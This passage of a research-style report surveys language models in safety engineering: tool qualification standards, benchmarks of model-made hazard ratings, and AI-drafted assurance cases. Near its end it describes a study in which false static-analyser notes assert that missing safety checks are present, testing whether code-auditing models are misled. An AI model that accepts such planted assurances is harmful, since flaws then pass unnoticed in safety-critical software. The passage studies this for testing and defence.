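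Wildmoser and colleagues suggest finding a tool's possible failures by applying HAZOP-style guide words to its output. For a list of requirement changes, "too many" would be an invented change, "wrong" a misread one and "too few" a missed one. The quoted excerpts in Cheng and colleagues' system help an engineer catch the first two, but Cheng and colleagues describe no dependable way to catch missed changes. The rating has to reflect the failure that is hardest to detect, so it would be hard to justify a better rating than TD3 for this use of a language model unless engineers also compare the documents themselves.

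The scheme's weak point is that the TD rating depends on the team's judgement. A team that overestimates its reviewers can assign TD1 to a hurried reading and get TCL1 without adding any check.

### Aviation and the draft standard for AI tools

Aviation has a separate standard for tool qualification, DO-330, which the European body EUROCAE publishes as ED-215. It dates from 2011, and the US Federal Aviation Administration recognised it in 2017. It has five qualification levels, TQL1 to TQL5, according to Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* Tan explains that the level depends on how the tool could affect the software's development and how critical the software is. Under the related software standard, DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output.

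The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applied similar reasoning to AI tools in a September 2026 paper for civil aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. EASA (2026) writes that a tool may not need qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". Otherwise, it should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Code from a language model hasn't been fully and independently verified if it has only passed a few tests, or if the same model wrote the tests.

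A new standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, should deal with AI tools more directly. The project page for the German version, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, lists the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety-related functions in the standard's scope. According to slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft has an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Comments on a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. Part 1 still appears to be unpublished, so the annex may change and suppliers can't yet rely on it as an agreed standard.

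Another forthcoming aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is for machine learning inside aircraft systems. ELISA gives its planned publication date as the end of 2026, and Tan still described it as a draft in October.

### Which tasks suit language models

The standards give little help in choosing where to use a language model. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026), a paper for the SAE World Congress in April, classifies possible uses by impact (how much harm the use could do), autonomy (how much the model does without a person) and observability (how easily people can see what is wrong with the result). Thomas and Wagner call this the IAO taxonomy in an extended version of the talk. They conclude that language models can substantially benefit safety-critical engineering but are a significant source of risk without appropriate safeguards.

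Observability, or how easily an engineer can notice an error, is the most useful addition because ISO 26262 already covers impact. In Cheng and colleagues' pipeline, a small update to the system model suits a language model fairly well because the engineer can see exactly what changed and reject it. A model working alone is less suited to finding requirement changes, because the engineer can't tell from its list whether a change is missing. Errors in the two tasks can have the same impact, since either could leave the brakes without a required function.

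Thomas and Wagner also warn against both relying on the tools too much and rejecting them without good reason. Suppose a language model and an engineer would each miss about a fifth of the requirement changes. Either mistake would leave the project relying on only one of them, and so missing about a fifth of the changes. If the engineer reads the documents first and then compares the results with the model's, the project gains a second, partly independent check. This saves no reading time, but it makes the requirements more reliable. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many changes engineers miss unaided, so it isn't clear whether their system does better or worse than current practice.

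### Whether checking the output is enough

The main objection to applying these rules to language models is that tool qualification was designed for predictable tools. Wildmoser and colleagues give a hypothetical error in a compression program, where version 7.3 corrupts files larger than 4 GB in one particular mode. Engineers who know about the error can avoid that mode, and a test that exposes it will do so each time it is run. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, and its provider may update it halfway through a project. Zafar (2025) argues in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* that this nondeterminism calls for careful human oversight and that the proposed safeguards still need testing in real conditions.

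Statistics are of limited help. Tan gives the standard rule that after *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. If a language model handles 300 requirement changes without an error, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, the next 2,000 changes would contain about 20 errors, with no indication of where they are. The rule also assumes that the model stays the same and that later changes resemble the first 300. One possible response is to qualify the whole workflow, including its checks, instead of the tool.

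Supporters of using these tools can reply that predictability doesn't matter, because only the output needs checking. For example, all 256 answers from the translated braking function can be checked, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Tan makes the same argument and tried it on the structural analysis of a section of wing spar. An AI-generated program for the part's geometry had to pass 23 fixed checks before the analysis could use it, and it passed them all at the first attempt. The computed stresses then looked favourable, but the team lacked enough evidence that a finer mesh would give the same values. Under rules set before the run, those results went to an engineer for judgement and did not count as a pass.

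This is a sensible way to handle incomplete evidence, although the example is a single demonstration by the framework's author. The geometry program passed immediately, so the run doesn't show how well the 23 checks would catch a faulty one.

The reply holds when a check covers every error that matters, compares the output with a correct reference that did not come from the same model, and stops the work if it finds a difference. The old braking function provides such a reference. A compiler checks only the rules of the modelling language, so it can catch a "." in place of "::" but not a misread approach speed. A list of requirement changes usually has no reference, because a supplier that already had a complete list would not need the tool. Checking the list fully means comparing the two documents again by another method, which uses up much of the time the language model saved.

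## Hazard analysis done by language models

As with requirement changes, nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare an analysis with. Engineers would still like help with hazard analysis because it is slow and repetitive. In STPA, a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios for how a loss might follow, as Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025).

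Research on the subject has grown quickly. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 26 discuss the idea without fully building anything, and many of the others test it on small or public examples. The most informative test so far uses real hazard analyses from the car industry. It separates describing what could go wrong from rating the risk, which engineers usually do together.

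### How a hazard gets its ASIL

Under ISO 26262, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early in a car's design. They rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and covers how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 means more than 10% of driving time, or almost every trip.
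- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and covers whether the driver or somebody else could prevent the harm. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) describes C0 as a hazard that people can reliably avoid and C3 as one that is difficult or impossible to control. In between, C1 means that at least 99% of drivers would cope, and C2 at least 90%.

The engineers then look up the ASIL in a table. For the highest severity, S3, it reads:

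| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | B | C | D |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E1 | QM | QM | A |

Each step down in severity lowers the grade by one. Only the worst combination gives a D. QM (quality management) means that the manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists an airbag that inflates unexpectedly as an example of D, a brake light failure as B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides as A.

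The top row shows how much the ASIL depends on controllability. If engineers rate a hazard C1 when it should be C3, its ASIL drops from D to B, and the design work, testing and tool qualification that follow will all be less rigorous. Later steps may not reveal the mistake, because they take the ASIL as given.

### What the SAFARI benchmark tests

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects and removed details that could identify the vehicle, project or supplier. Certified safety engineers had written the cases in workshops. Every case concerns the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force or torque that nobody requested. The cases differ in the driving situation, including the manoeuvre, road, weather, visibility, speeds and nearby road users.

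Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did two tasks on 1,000 of the cases. In the first, they described the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. In the second, they rated exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the ASIL. Each prompt included three solved cases as examples.

The benchmark does not test whether a model can find a hazard, because the input already includes the failure and the vehicle-level hazard. A model that would not have identified unintended acceleration by itself could still do well.

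For the first task, another language model compared each description with the engineers' version and scored it from 1 to 5, which Wu and colleagues rescaled to between 0 and 1. Its scores agreed closely with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs. The models mostly scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk. But the best score for describing the hazardous event, including its causes and circumstances, was 0.2, or about 1.8 points out of 5. These scores suggest that the models' hazard narratives often differ from what the engineers wrote, though many may still be plausible, as Wu and colleagues conclude.

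The marking may be slightly harsh. In one published example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 m behind a slower car. In the engineers' description the road runs downhill, while in the model's it is straight and the distance is missing. Wu and colleagues treat this as a failure to preserve context, but the scenario as they print it doesn't mention a slope, so it is unclear how the model could have included one.

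### What an ASIL score of 0.261 means

Wu and colleagues measure the ratings mainly with macro-F1. For each grade, the F1 score combines precision *P* (the share of the model's Bs, for example, that really are B) with recall *R* (the share of real Bs that the model finds):

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. Suppose 70 of 100 hazards are QM, 15 are A, 10 are B and 5 are C. A model that always answers QM is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for QM and zero for the other three grades, so its macro-F1 is only 0.21. That low score makes macro-F1 useful for a safety benchmark, because the model has missed every hazard that needed special measures.

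GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 for ASIL, at 0.261, and gave the right grade in 41.5% of cases. The best scores were 0.514 for severity, 0.318 for exposure and 0.216 for controllability.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program for comparison. It rates severity from the difference in speed, or as S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. It rates controllability as C2 if there is no driver or the other road user is within a set safe distance, and as C0 otherwise. The program scored 0.171 for ASIL, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. For controllability, it did better than 13 of the 18.

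### Step-by-step prompting made under-rating more common

Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering lowered the ASIL macro-F1 of seven of the nine, although this technique often helps with difficult problems. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.261 to 0.122. The technique did help the models estimate how long a fault can last before it causes harm.

The errors also became more dangerous. The models wrongly gave QM to 14.9% of the hazards that the engineers had graded A, B or C without step-by-step reasoning, and to 41.0% with it. For hazards graded C, the highest grade in the benchmark, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A supplier that relied on those ratings would apply no ISO 26262 safety measures to about two in five of its most serious hazards.

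Accuracy alone can hide the under-rating of hazards. Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3% with step-by-step prompting, the best result of any model. But because the benchmark contains many QM cases, a model can gain accuracy by answering QM more often while overlooking more of the hazards that matter. Wu and colleagues report under-rating only for all nine models combined, so they don't show how much of Qwen's gain came from answering QM more often. An engineer would need to know that before using accuracy to choose a model.

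The written reasoning may also make a wrong rating look more convincing, since a reviewer sees an orderly argument for it.

### Missing context and misjudged controllability

Wu and colleagues examined representative errors and found two recurring kinds. The models left out circumstances such as a bend, a slippery surface, poor visibility or surrounding traffic when describing hazards, and they misjudged what a driver could do when rating the hazards.

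In one published case, a car slows down from 40 km/h at an urban junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 m ahead. The engineers rated it E4, S3 and C1, which gives B. The model produced the same exposure and severity ratings but rated controllability C3, which gives D. According to Wu and colleagues, the model's rating was based mainly on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the distance available.

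A rough calculation supports the engineers. At 40 km/h a car covers 11 m in the second that a driver might take to react. Braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 9 m, so the car stops after about 20 m, provided the brakes can overcome the unwanted drive force. On ice, where it might manage only 2 m/s², the car would need about 42 m and would hit the person. Leaving "slippery" out of the description can therefore change the controllability rating from C1 to C3. (Ice is also rarer than dry road, so the exposure rating should fall too, and the engineers have to work out both.)

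In this case the model's rating was too high, which is a mistake on the safe side. But if a model marks many hazards as D, the project does its most demanding work on some that don't need it, and engineers may start to ignore the ratings.

### How far the reference ratings are a matter of judgement

A low score could also mean that the engineers' ratings are arbitrary. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that ISO 26262 leaves the classification of hazards to experts' skills and mental models, and that ratings vary between experts and even when the same expert repeats the exercise.

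Exposure is especially ambiguous. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that it can mean either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up. Suppose a driver reverses out of a driveway at the start of almost every trip, which takes 10 seconds of a 30-minute drive. This is E4 by frequency, but E2 by duration because it takes up about 0.6% of the time. With S3 and C3, using frequency gives D and using duration gives B.

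Controllability is hard to measure too. By Tan's rule for failure rates, a team would have to see about 300 drivers cope without a failure before it could claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of drivers would. Few teams run such a trial for one hazard, so most discuss the hazard and agree on a rating.

Written rules can make the ratings more consistent. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017), researchers gave raters a set of rules and revised it after their experiments. The ratings varied less, but raters still disagreed over any rule that left room for interpretation.

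Two engineers reviewed each SAFARI case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements. Two engineers rating the same situations from scratch would probably agree less often, because the SAFARI reviewers had been trained together on the definitions and difficult cases and were checking existing analyses. The 90% covers all the reviewed fields, so agreement on controllability alone could be lower.

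Even so, disputed references can't explain most of the gap between 90% and the models' best accuracy of 53%, or why a change of prompt nearly tripled how often the same models rated the same hazards QM. An engineer can defend an unusual rating by explaining the assumptions behind it, but nobody can defend a rating that way if it depends on how the request was phrased.

### Results for STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and product risk

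The early trials of ChatGPT are now mostly of historical interest. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for STPA of an emergency braking system and an electricity demand management system, and found that it could be inadequate without human intervention because it was unreliable. *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* describes a trial of language models for HARA in an industrial workflow, in which experts still needed to review and change the results.

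*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) shows a more basic problem. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that could lead to a loss, such as two aircraft flying too close together. When asked for a satellite's hazards, ChatGPT listed component failures, such as a processing unit that does not execute commands correctly. After a correction, it listed more component failures and stated that they followed the STPA guideline. Starting from component failures defeats much of the purpose of using STPA instead of FMEA.

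Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that Charalampidou and colleagues (2024) found about half of ChatGPT-4's STPA outputs correct. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and another systems-based method without help. Both models showed weaknesses, although ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

The best published STPA result comes from Raeisdanaei and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel braking system and a list of losses and hazards, then asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

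The 98% is hard to accept. The list of hazards came from a textbook chapter and included some from other systems, and 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned these unrelated hazards. One was that a satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection, which is true but of no use in designing aircraft brakes. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the study defines an output as incorrect if it does not pertain to the system or its environment. Without them, only 27 of the 50 scenarios, or 54%, count as correct and useful. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the answers in training, because the example comes from a public handbook.

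*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on the same piping diagram and compared their HAZOP worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet can therefore closely resemble an expert's even when most of its entries are invalid. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards. For example, a model might propose an instruction to watch a tank's level to prevent overfilling, when a valve that shuts automatically would give better protection.

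FMEA has the most papers, 29 of the 90 reviewed by Gangopadhyay and colleagues, but ten of those are discussion papers. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025) tested ChatGPT on six consumer products and surveyed product safety professionals about the results. ChatGPT did better at brainstorming failures and ways to reduce risk than at giving guidance, which the professionals found too generic and occasionally outlandish.

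Scores in an FMEA are also easy to distort. Teams often multiply three ratings from 1 to 10, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, to decide which failures to deal with first. Suppose a cracked weld on the pump bracket gets 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for detection, for a total of 216. If a language model wrongly assumes that the factory X-rays every weld, it might rate detection at 2, which lowers the total to 54 and may move the weld to the bottom of the list. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that even when the inspection is real, the better detection rating does not reduce the hazard itself.

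| Method | Study and models | Main result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARA | Wu and colleagues, 2026, nine models including GPT-5.5 | Best ASIL macro-F1 of 0.261 | Ratings of hazards that the engineers had already identified |
| HAZOP | Lee and colleagues, 2026, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini | 19–37% valid | Scenarios that the models wrote |
| STPA | Charalampidou and colleagues, 2024, ChatGPT-4 | About half correct | Outputs that the model wrote |
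| STPA | Raeisdanaei and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | 78% of control actions and 98% of scenarios correct and useful | Outputs that the model wrote |
| FMEA and product risk | *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, 2025, ChatGPT | Better at brainstorming than at guidance | Professionals' opinions of the outputs |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each study defines a good answer differently. The HAZOP and STPA results come from models much less advanced than those in SAFARI, so newer models may do better. SAFARI is the only one of these tests that used recent models on a large number of real cases, and the models' ratings were still poor.

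### Breadth, speed and a link that experts missed

The evidence in favour of language models is strongest for producing ideas, as in the test on consumer products. Gangopadhyay and colleagues also conclude from their review that language models quickly produce useful candidates, although many are generic or duplicates. In brainstorming, a bad suggestion wastes a little of a reviewer's time, while a good one may prevent an accident, so a fairly low success rate can be acceptable.

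Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked a language model which hazards could lead to which losses in five textbook systems, and compared its 75 answers with the STPA handbook. The model found every link in the handbook. For a radiation therapy machine, half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook, but the researchers checked and found that some of these were valid links that experts had overlooked. For example, the handbook doesn't connect the hazard of exposing a non-patient to radiation with the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". This was a missing link between two items in the handbook rather than a new hazard, but a gap like that can leave a project's records without a reason for a safety measure.

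Time savings are plausible but less well established. Lee and colleagues report a computing cost of about one cent per HAZOP worksheet for Llama, but an engineer's time to review the worksheet costs more. Gemini wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet. If its validity rate was within the range for the four models, between 7 and 13 of those would be valid. If each scenario takes five minutes to assess, the engineer spends nearly three hours finding the valid ones. Whether that is quicker than writing them unaided depends on the engineer and on how a draft affects their own search for hazards.

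### Why missed hazards are hard to count

The results in the table don't measure how many hazards the models missed. A model could score 100% on the quality of its output by writing ten excellent scenarios, even if it missed an explosion hazard. Gangopadhyay and colleagues list missed rare hazards among the recurring problems and recommend testing coverage against experts' analyses of private or newly built examples, which can't have been in the models' training data.

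Even an expert's list of hazards is incomplete, but a project can roughly estimate how many hazards an engineer and a model have both missed by comparing lists they made separately. Suppose an engineer finds 40 valid hazards without seeing the model's output, the model finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The model has found 24 of the engineer's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all hazards, the total is about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 46, so about four are still missing.

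This assumes that the model is no more likely to find a hazard the engineer found than one the engineer missed. In practice both will find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A hazard that neither would ever think of has no effect on the calculation. Four is therefore better treated as a minimum. The comparison is also impossible if the engineer reads the model's list first.

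### A tool that checks its own hazard analysis

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool that combines a language model with ordinary code. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure, which is STPA's map of controllers and commands. The code then creates four slots for every command: withholding it, giving it when that is dangerous, giving it at the wrong time, and stopping it too soon or continuing it too long.

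The model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. Eight programs then check the analysis for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards, overconfident claims and missing limitations. The tool can also run several models on the same system and compare their results. It won't produce a PDF or send an email until the errors are gone or an engineer has recorded a reason for overriding them.

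Tetteh and colleagues tested the written instructions that the tool gives its model, using 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations or skipped slots. Giving the model 21 rules specific to hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is good evidence that specific instructions improve how a model writes up an analysis, at least by the researchers' own marking scheme.

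Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself as if it were safety equipment. Its possible failures led them to eight more rules, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. In an exploratory run, the tool seemed to find more of these rules by itself when it had stronger instructions. When they repeated the test under controlled settings, the effect disappeared, and the version with no instructions found the most. A single run of a language model can therefore easily mislead its developers.

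The slots guarantee completeness only for the commands in the control structure. If the model leaves out a controller that gives five commands, the 20 slots for those commands won't exist, and every check will still pass. Existing slots can also contain misleading entries. When one model returned eight incomplete answers, the tool entered them as "not applicable". The tool logs these replacements, but someone reading only the report could conclude that those commands were safe.

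The automatic checks also mainly test form. The requirement "The driver SHALL brake within 200 ms of the warning" would satisfy the tool's rules on naming who is responsible, using the active voice and giving a measurable number, even though drivers usually need about a second to react.

Comparing models is of limited help. On three ordinary systems, including emergency braking and an infusion pump, the average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. The longer list may contain hazards that the shorter one misses, or a lot of padding. Nobody knows which, because Tetteh and colleagues had no independent safety engineers score the analyses. They call such scoring the most important validation still to do.

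Engineers could remove the largest gap by drawing the control structure themselves before the tool creates its slots, as in Raeisdanaei and colleagues' method. A missing controller would then be an engineer's mistake, and a second engineer who knows the system could find it by checking one diagram instead of 183 control actions.

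## Safety arguments and nuclear licence documents written with AI

After engineers analyse a design's hazards, they have to persuade others that the design deals with them. In many industries they do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A language model can write text of this kind in minutes, so researchers have proposed using one to draft assurance cases, look for weaknesses in them and review them. The US Department of Energy (DOE) is funding work on a similar tool for nuclear licence documents.

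### How an assurance case works

An assurance case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a concrete fact such as a test result, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each directly. Many draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has a separate symbol for each kind of element.

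Suppose a company wants to inspect power lines in winter with a small drone. Its main claim is that the drone has enough charge to complete its mission. An inspection takes 20 minutes and the company wants a 20% reserve, so the battery has to last 24 minutes. A language model drafts the case and supports the main claim with three narrower ones:

| Narrower claim | Evidence cited | What the evidence covers |
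|---|---|---|
| The battery lasts at least 24 minutes | A test report giving 26 minutes | A new battery, with the drone hovering indoors at 20 °C |
| The battery monitor is accurate | A calibration certificate | The same monitor with an older type of battery |
| The pilot knows how to respond to a low reading | A training record | A course on an earlier drone that had no monitor |

None of the evidence in the table supports the claim beside it. A reviewer who looks only for invented references will miss this, because every document exists and the draft quotes each one correctly. The draft might state that "testing demonstrates a flight time of 26 minutes, comfortably above the required 24", which would read the same whether the test took place in a warm room or in the snow. If cold weather cuts the battery's capacity by a quarter, the flight time falls to 19.5 minutes and the drone comes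 down before it finishes the inspection.

Language models can also invent facts about the system. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model answers that it is, citing infrared sensors that the car doesn't have. Anyone who knows the car can catch this mistake, but someone has to read the test report to catch the mistakes in the drone case.

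People write bad assurance cases too. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) cites the crash of a British Nimrod aircraft as an example of the confirmation bias that can arise when engineers focus on proving a claim. To counter this bias, some engineers add defeaters, which are explicit reasons to doubt part of the case. A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument to a claim, such as the log of a winter flight that ended with a flat battery. An undercutting defeater challenges the link between evidence and claim, for instance by noting that the test took place indoors. Engineers then resolve each defeater or record it as a remaining risk.

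### NASA's review of the evidence

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed the literature to learn whether there was "any science behind the buzz" about language models in certification. Their slides, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), list 14 works, including four workshop papers, four preprints and two theses. Seven propose generating arguments, six propose generating defeaters, and four propose translating parts of an argument into a formal language for further analysis; some propose more than one use. Only eight of the 14 describe a study of how well the idea works.

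Four of the works asked a model questions about assurance cases, such as how many kinds of element a goal structure has. The answers are in manuals that anyone can read online. A model could also answer every question about the notation correctly and still accept an indoor battery test as evidence of battery performance on winter flights.

Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples came from academic papers older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating them. The examples were also small and left out much of what aviation standards such as DO-178C require. Other studies compared models or prompts with each other, but the best of several models may still be worse than an engineer. Graydon and Lehman therefore conclude that there is no evidence of an ability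 that generalises to full safety arguments in any field.

*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) shows how difficult it is to evaluate AI-written safety arguments by more than their match to an existing answer. Two models filled in standard argument patterns. Two of the paper's authors, both experienced in assurance, then rated 40 of the resulting cases for usefulness, coherence and valid points that the human experts had missed. But the raters were judging their own project's output, and ratings of the text don't show whether a team using the tool would produce a safer system.

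Graydon and Lehman set a higher standard by requiring a process that uses a language model to be at least as effective as the relevant alternatives. The obvious alternative is an engineer working unaided, but they also suggest engineers with a library of argument patterns or a checklist of common defeaters. The comparison is demanding but fair, because a checklist costs very little and doesn't fabricate details such as an infrared sensor. Graydon and Lehman also want experiments to test the people and tools together, since supervising a model's argument is a different task from writing one. Their 14 research questions include whether engineers would still notice counter-evidence, ask for more evidence when they need it, and spend less on certification overall.

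Graydon and Lehman also doubt that AI will save money. Cutting costs is a goal in six of the 14 works, but they reply that thinking is the hard part of an assurance case, and that automating some of the typing may not save enough to justify a risk to safety. This argument is less convincing than their criticism of the studies, because in their own slides they attribute the expense to gathering data as well as to thinking, and keeping references to 400 documents consistent is slow work that needs little insight. Overall, they conclude that the studies have not shown the tools to be effective, that there are good reasons to think using them might reduce safety or fail to lower costs, and that they remain experimental.

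It is less clear whether the slow work is useful in itself. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes between struggle that helps people produce good cases and struggle they must overcome to produce them. An engineer who has to explain in writing why the battery test applies to winter flights may discover that it doesn't, and could miss this if a tool wrote the explanation. The same engineer learns nothing from renumbering references. It would therefore make sense to automate the references and leave the explanations to people, but a tool that drafts whole sections automates both.

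### Finding reasons to doubt a claim

Language models have done better at looking for defeaters. Gohar and Lutz gave GPT-3.5, now a very old model, one claim at a time from two assurance cases. The first covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) from its own particle beams, and has 61 claims and 103 defeaters. The second covers a drone's battery, and has 6 claims and 20 defeaters. They prompted the model to act as an expert safety analyst and find every defeater, but gave it no other information about either system.

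In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully identified more than half of the analysts' defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17, or about 14%. When the researchers asked for more defeaters on the drone's battery, it produced five reasonable ones the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might have to keep dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen and can drain the battery.

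The LHC case was public, so it may have been in GPT-3.5's training data. Gohar and Lutz's team had only recently written the drone case, so the similar result there is more persuasive, even though it rests on only 20 defeaters. The team mentions redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints, but doesn't report how many of these an engineer would have to read.

The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed tended to question an unstated assumption. One LHC claim depended on the system detecting the loss of a particular 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, because another signal with a similar frequency might be mistaken for it. GPT-3.5 did not question the choice of signal. In the drone example, too, the evidence looks sound because nobody wrote down the assumption that the test conditions resemble winter.

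Viger's evaluation comes closer to what Graydon and Lehman asked for because it includes people doing assurance work. Three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters. About 52% gave concrete information on what the problem was, where it was and why it mattered, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. Eight practitioners then used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the people and about 30% only from the model. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

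This counts in the tool's favour, although its developers ran the evaluation and adopting a defeater doesn't prove that it matters. Viger's slides also report no comparison with a checklist, which might have prompted many of the same ideas with less effort.

Viger argues that using AI to suggest defeaters is relatively safe because an invented defeater makes engineers too cautious, whereas an invented assurance makes them overconfident. That is true of any single defeater, but the practitioners rejected about two in three suggestions, and reading them takes time that engineers could spend on the evidence. A case with 100 resolved defeaters can also look thoroughly tested even if nobody has raised the most important one. Graydon and Lehman note that some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are ordinary failure conditions that a hazard analysis should already contain.

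Viger's argument also depends on an engineer reviewing each defeater. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) proposes scoring defeaters with software instead, because manual validation is expensive and doesn't scale to systems that keep changing. It tests the idea on the same LHC case and on a case for adaptive cruise control, which is also Viger's running example. Much of the published evidence therefore comes from the same few systems.

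### Reviewing a finished case

Yu and colleagues had language models review whole assurance cases against four criteria from the GSN standard, which lists them in order of increasing difficulty. Applied to the drone, they work like this:

| Criterion | What the reviewer checks | A fault it could reveal in the drone case |
|---|---|---|
| Argument comprehension | How each claim connects to its evidence | Nothing links the calibration certificate to a claim |
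| Well-formedness | Circular arguments and unsupported claims | The case calls the battery adequate because the mission is safe, and the mission safe because the battery is adequate |
| Expressive sufficiency | Whether the case is complete and unambiguous | "Mission" might or might not include the flight home |
| Argument criticism and defeat | Whether the evidence is enough to justify the conclusion | The indoor test doesn't establish the flight time in winter |

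Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) reviewed cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems, but they sometimes invented facts or gave advice too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that models can assist reviewers but can't yet replace them.

A human reviewer of a long safety case may spend so much effort working out what the argument is that the review concentrates on presentation. A model could help with the first two criteria, which are mostly about structure. The fourth criterion would expose all three faults in the drone case, but applying it requires knowledge of the system.

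Newer models would probably do better, but they would still be limited by the prompts, which contain the text of the assurance case and not the reports it cites. If the case omits the temperature of the battery test, no model can determine from the text alone that the test took place indoors. The step-by-step instructions also allow the model to skip the search for issues if the case has none, which can't be established without searching.

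### Whether a second model is an independent check

A developer could also give the reviewing model the test reports, but the model would need to read them rather than accept the case's description of them. Liu and Gao (2026) tested something similar in *Trusting the Tool*, a study of language models that audit code for security flaws. Such models often receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao looked at what happens when those notes are wrong.

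The researchers took pairs of functions written in C or C++, one with a known flaw and the other with the flaw repaired. They kept each function's code the same and changed only the notes. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, or raised a false alarm that an existing check was missing. One false assurance said that line 12 checked whether a number was negative, when line 12 only returned an error value. The model was given the code and could have used it to refute either kind of false note.

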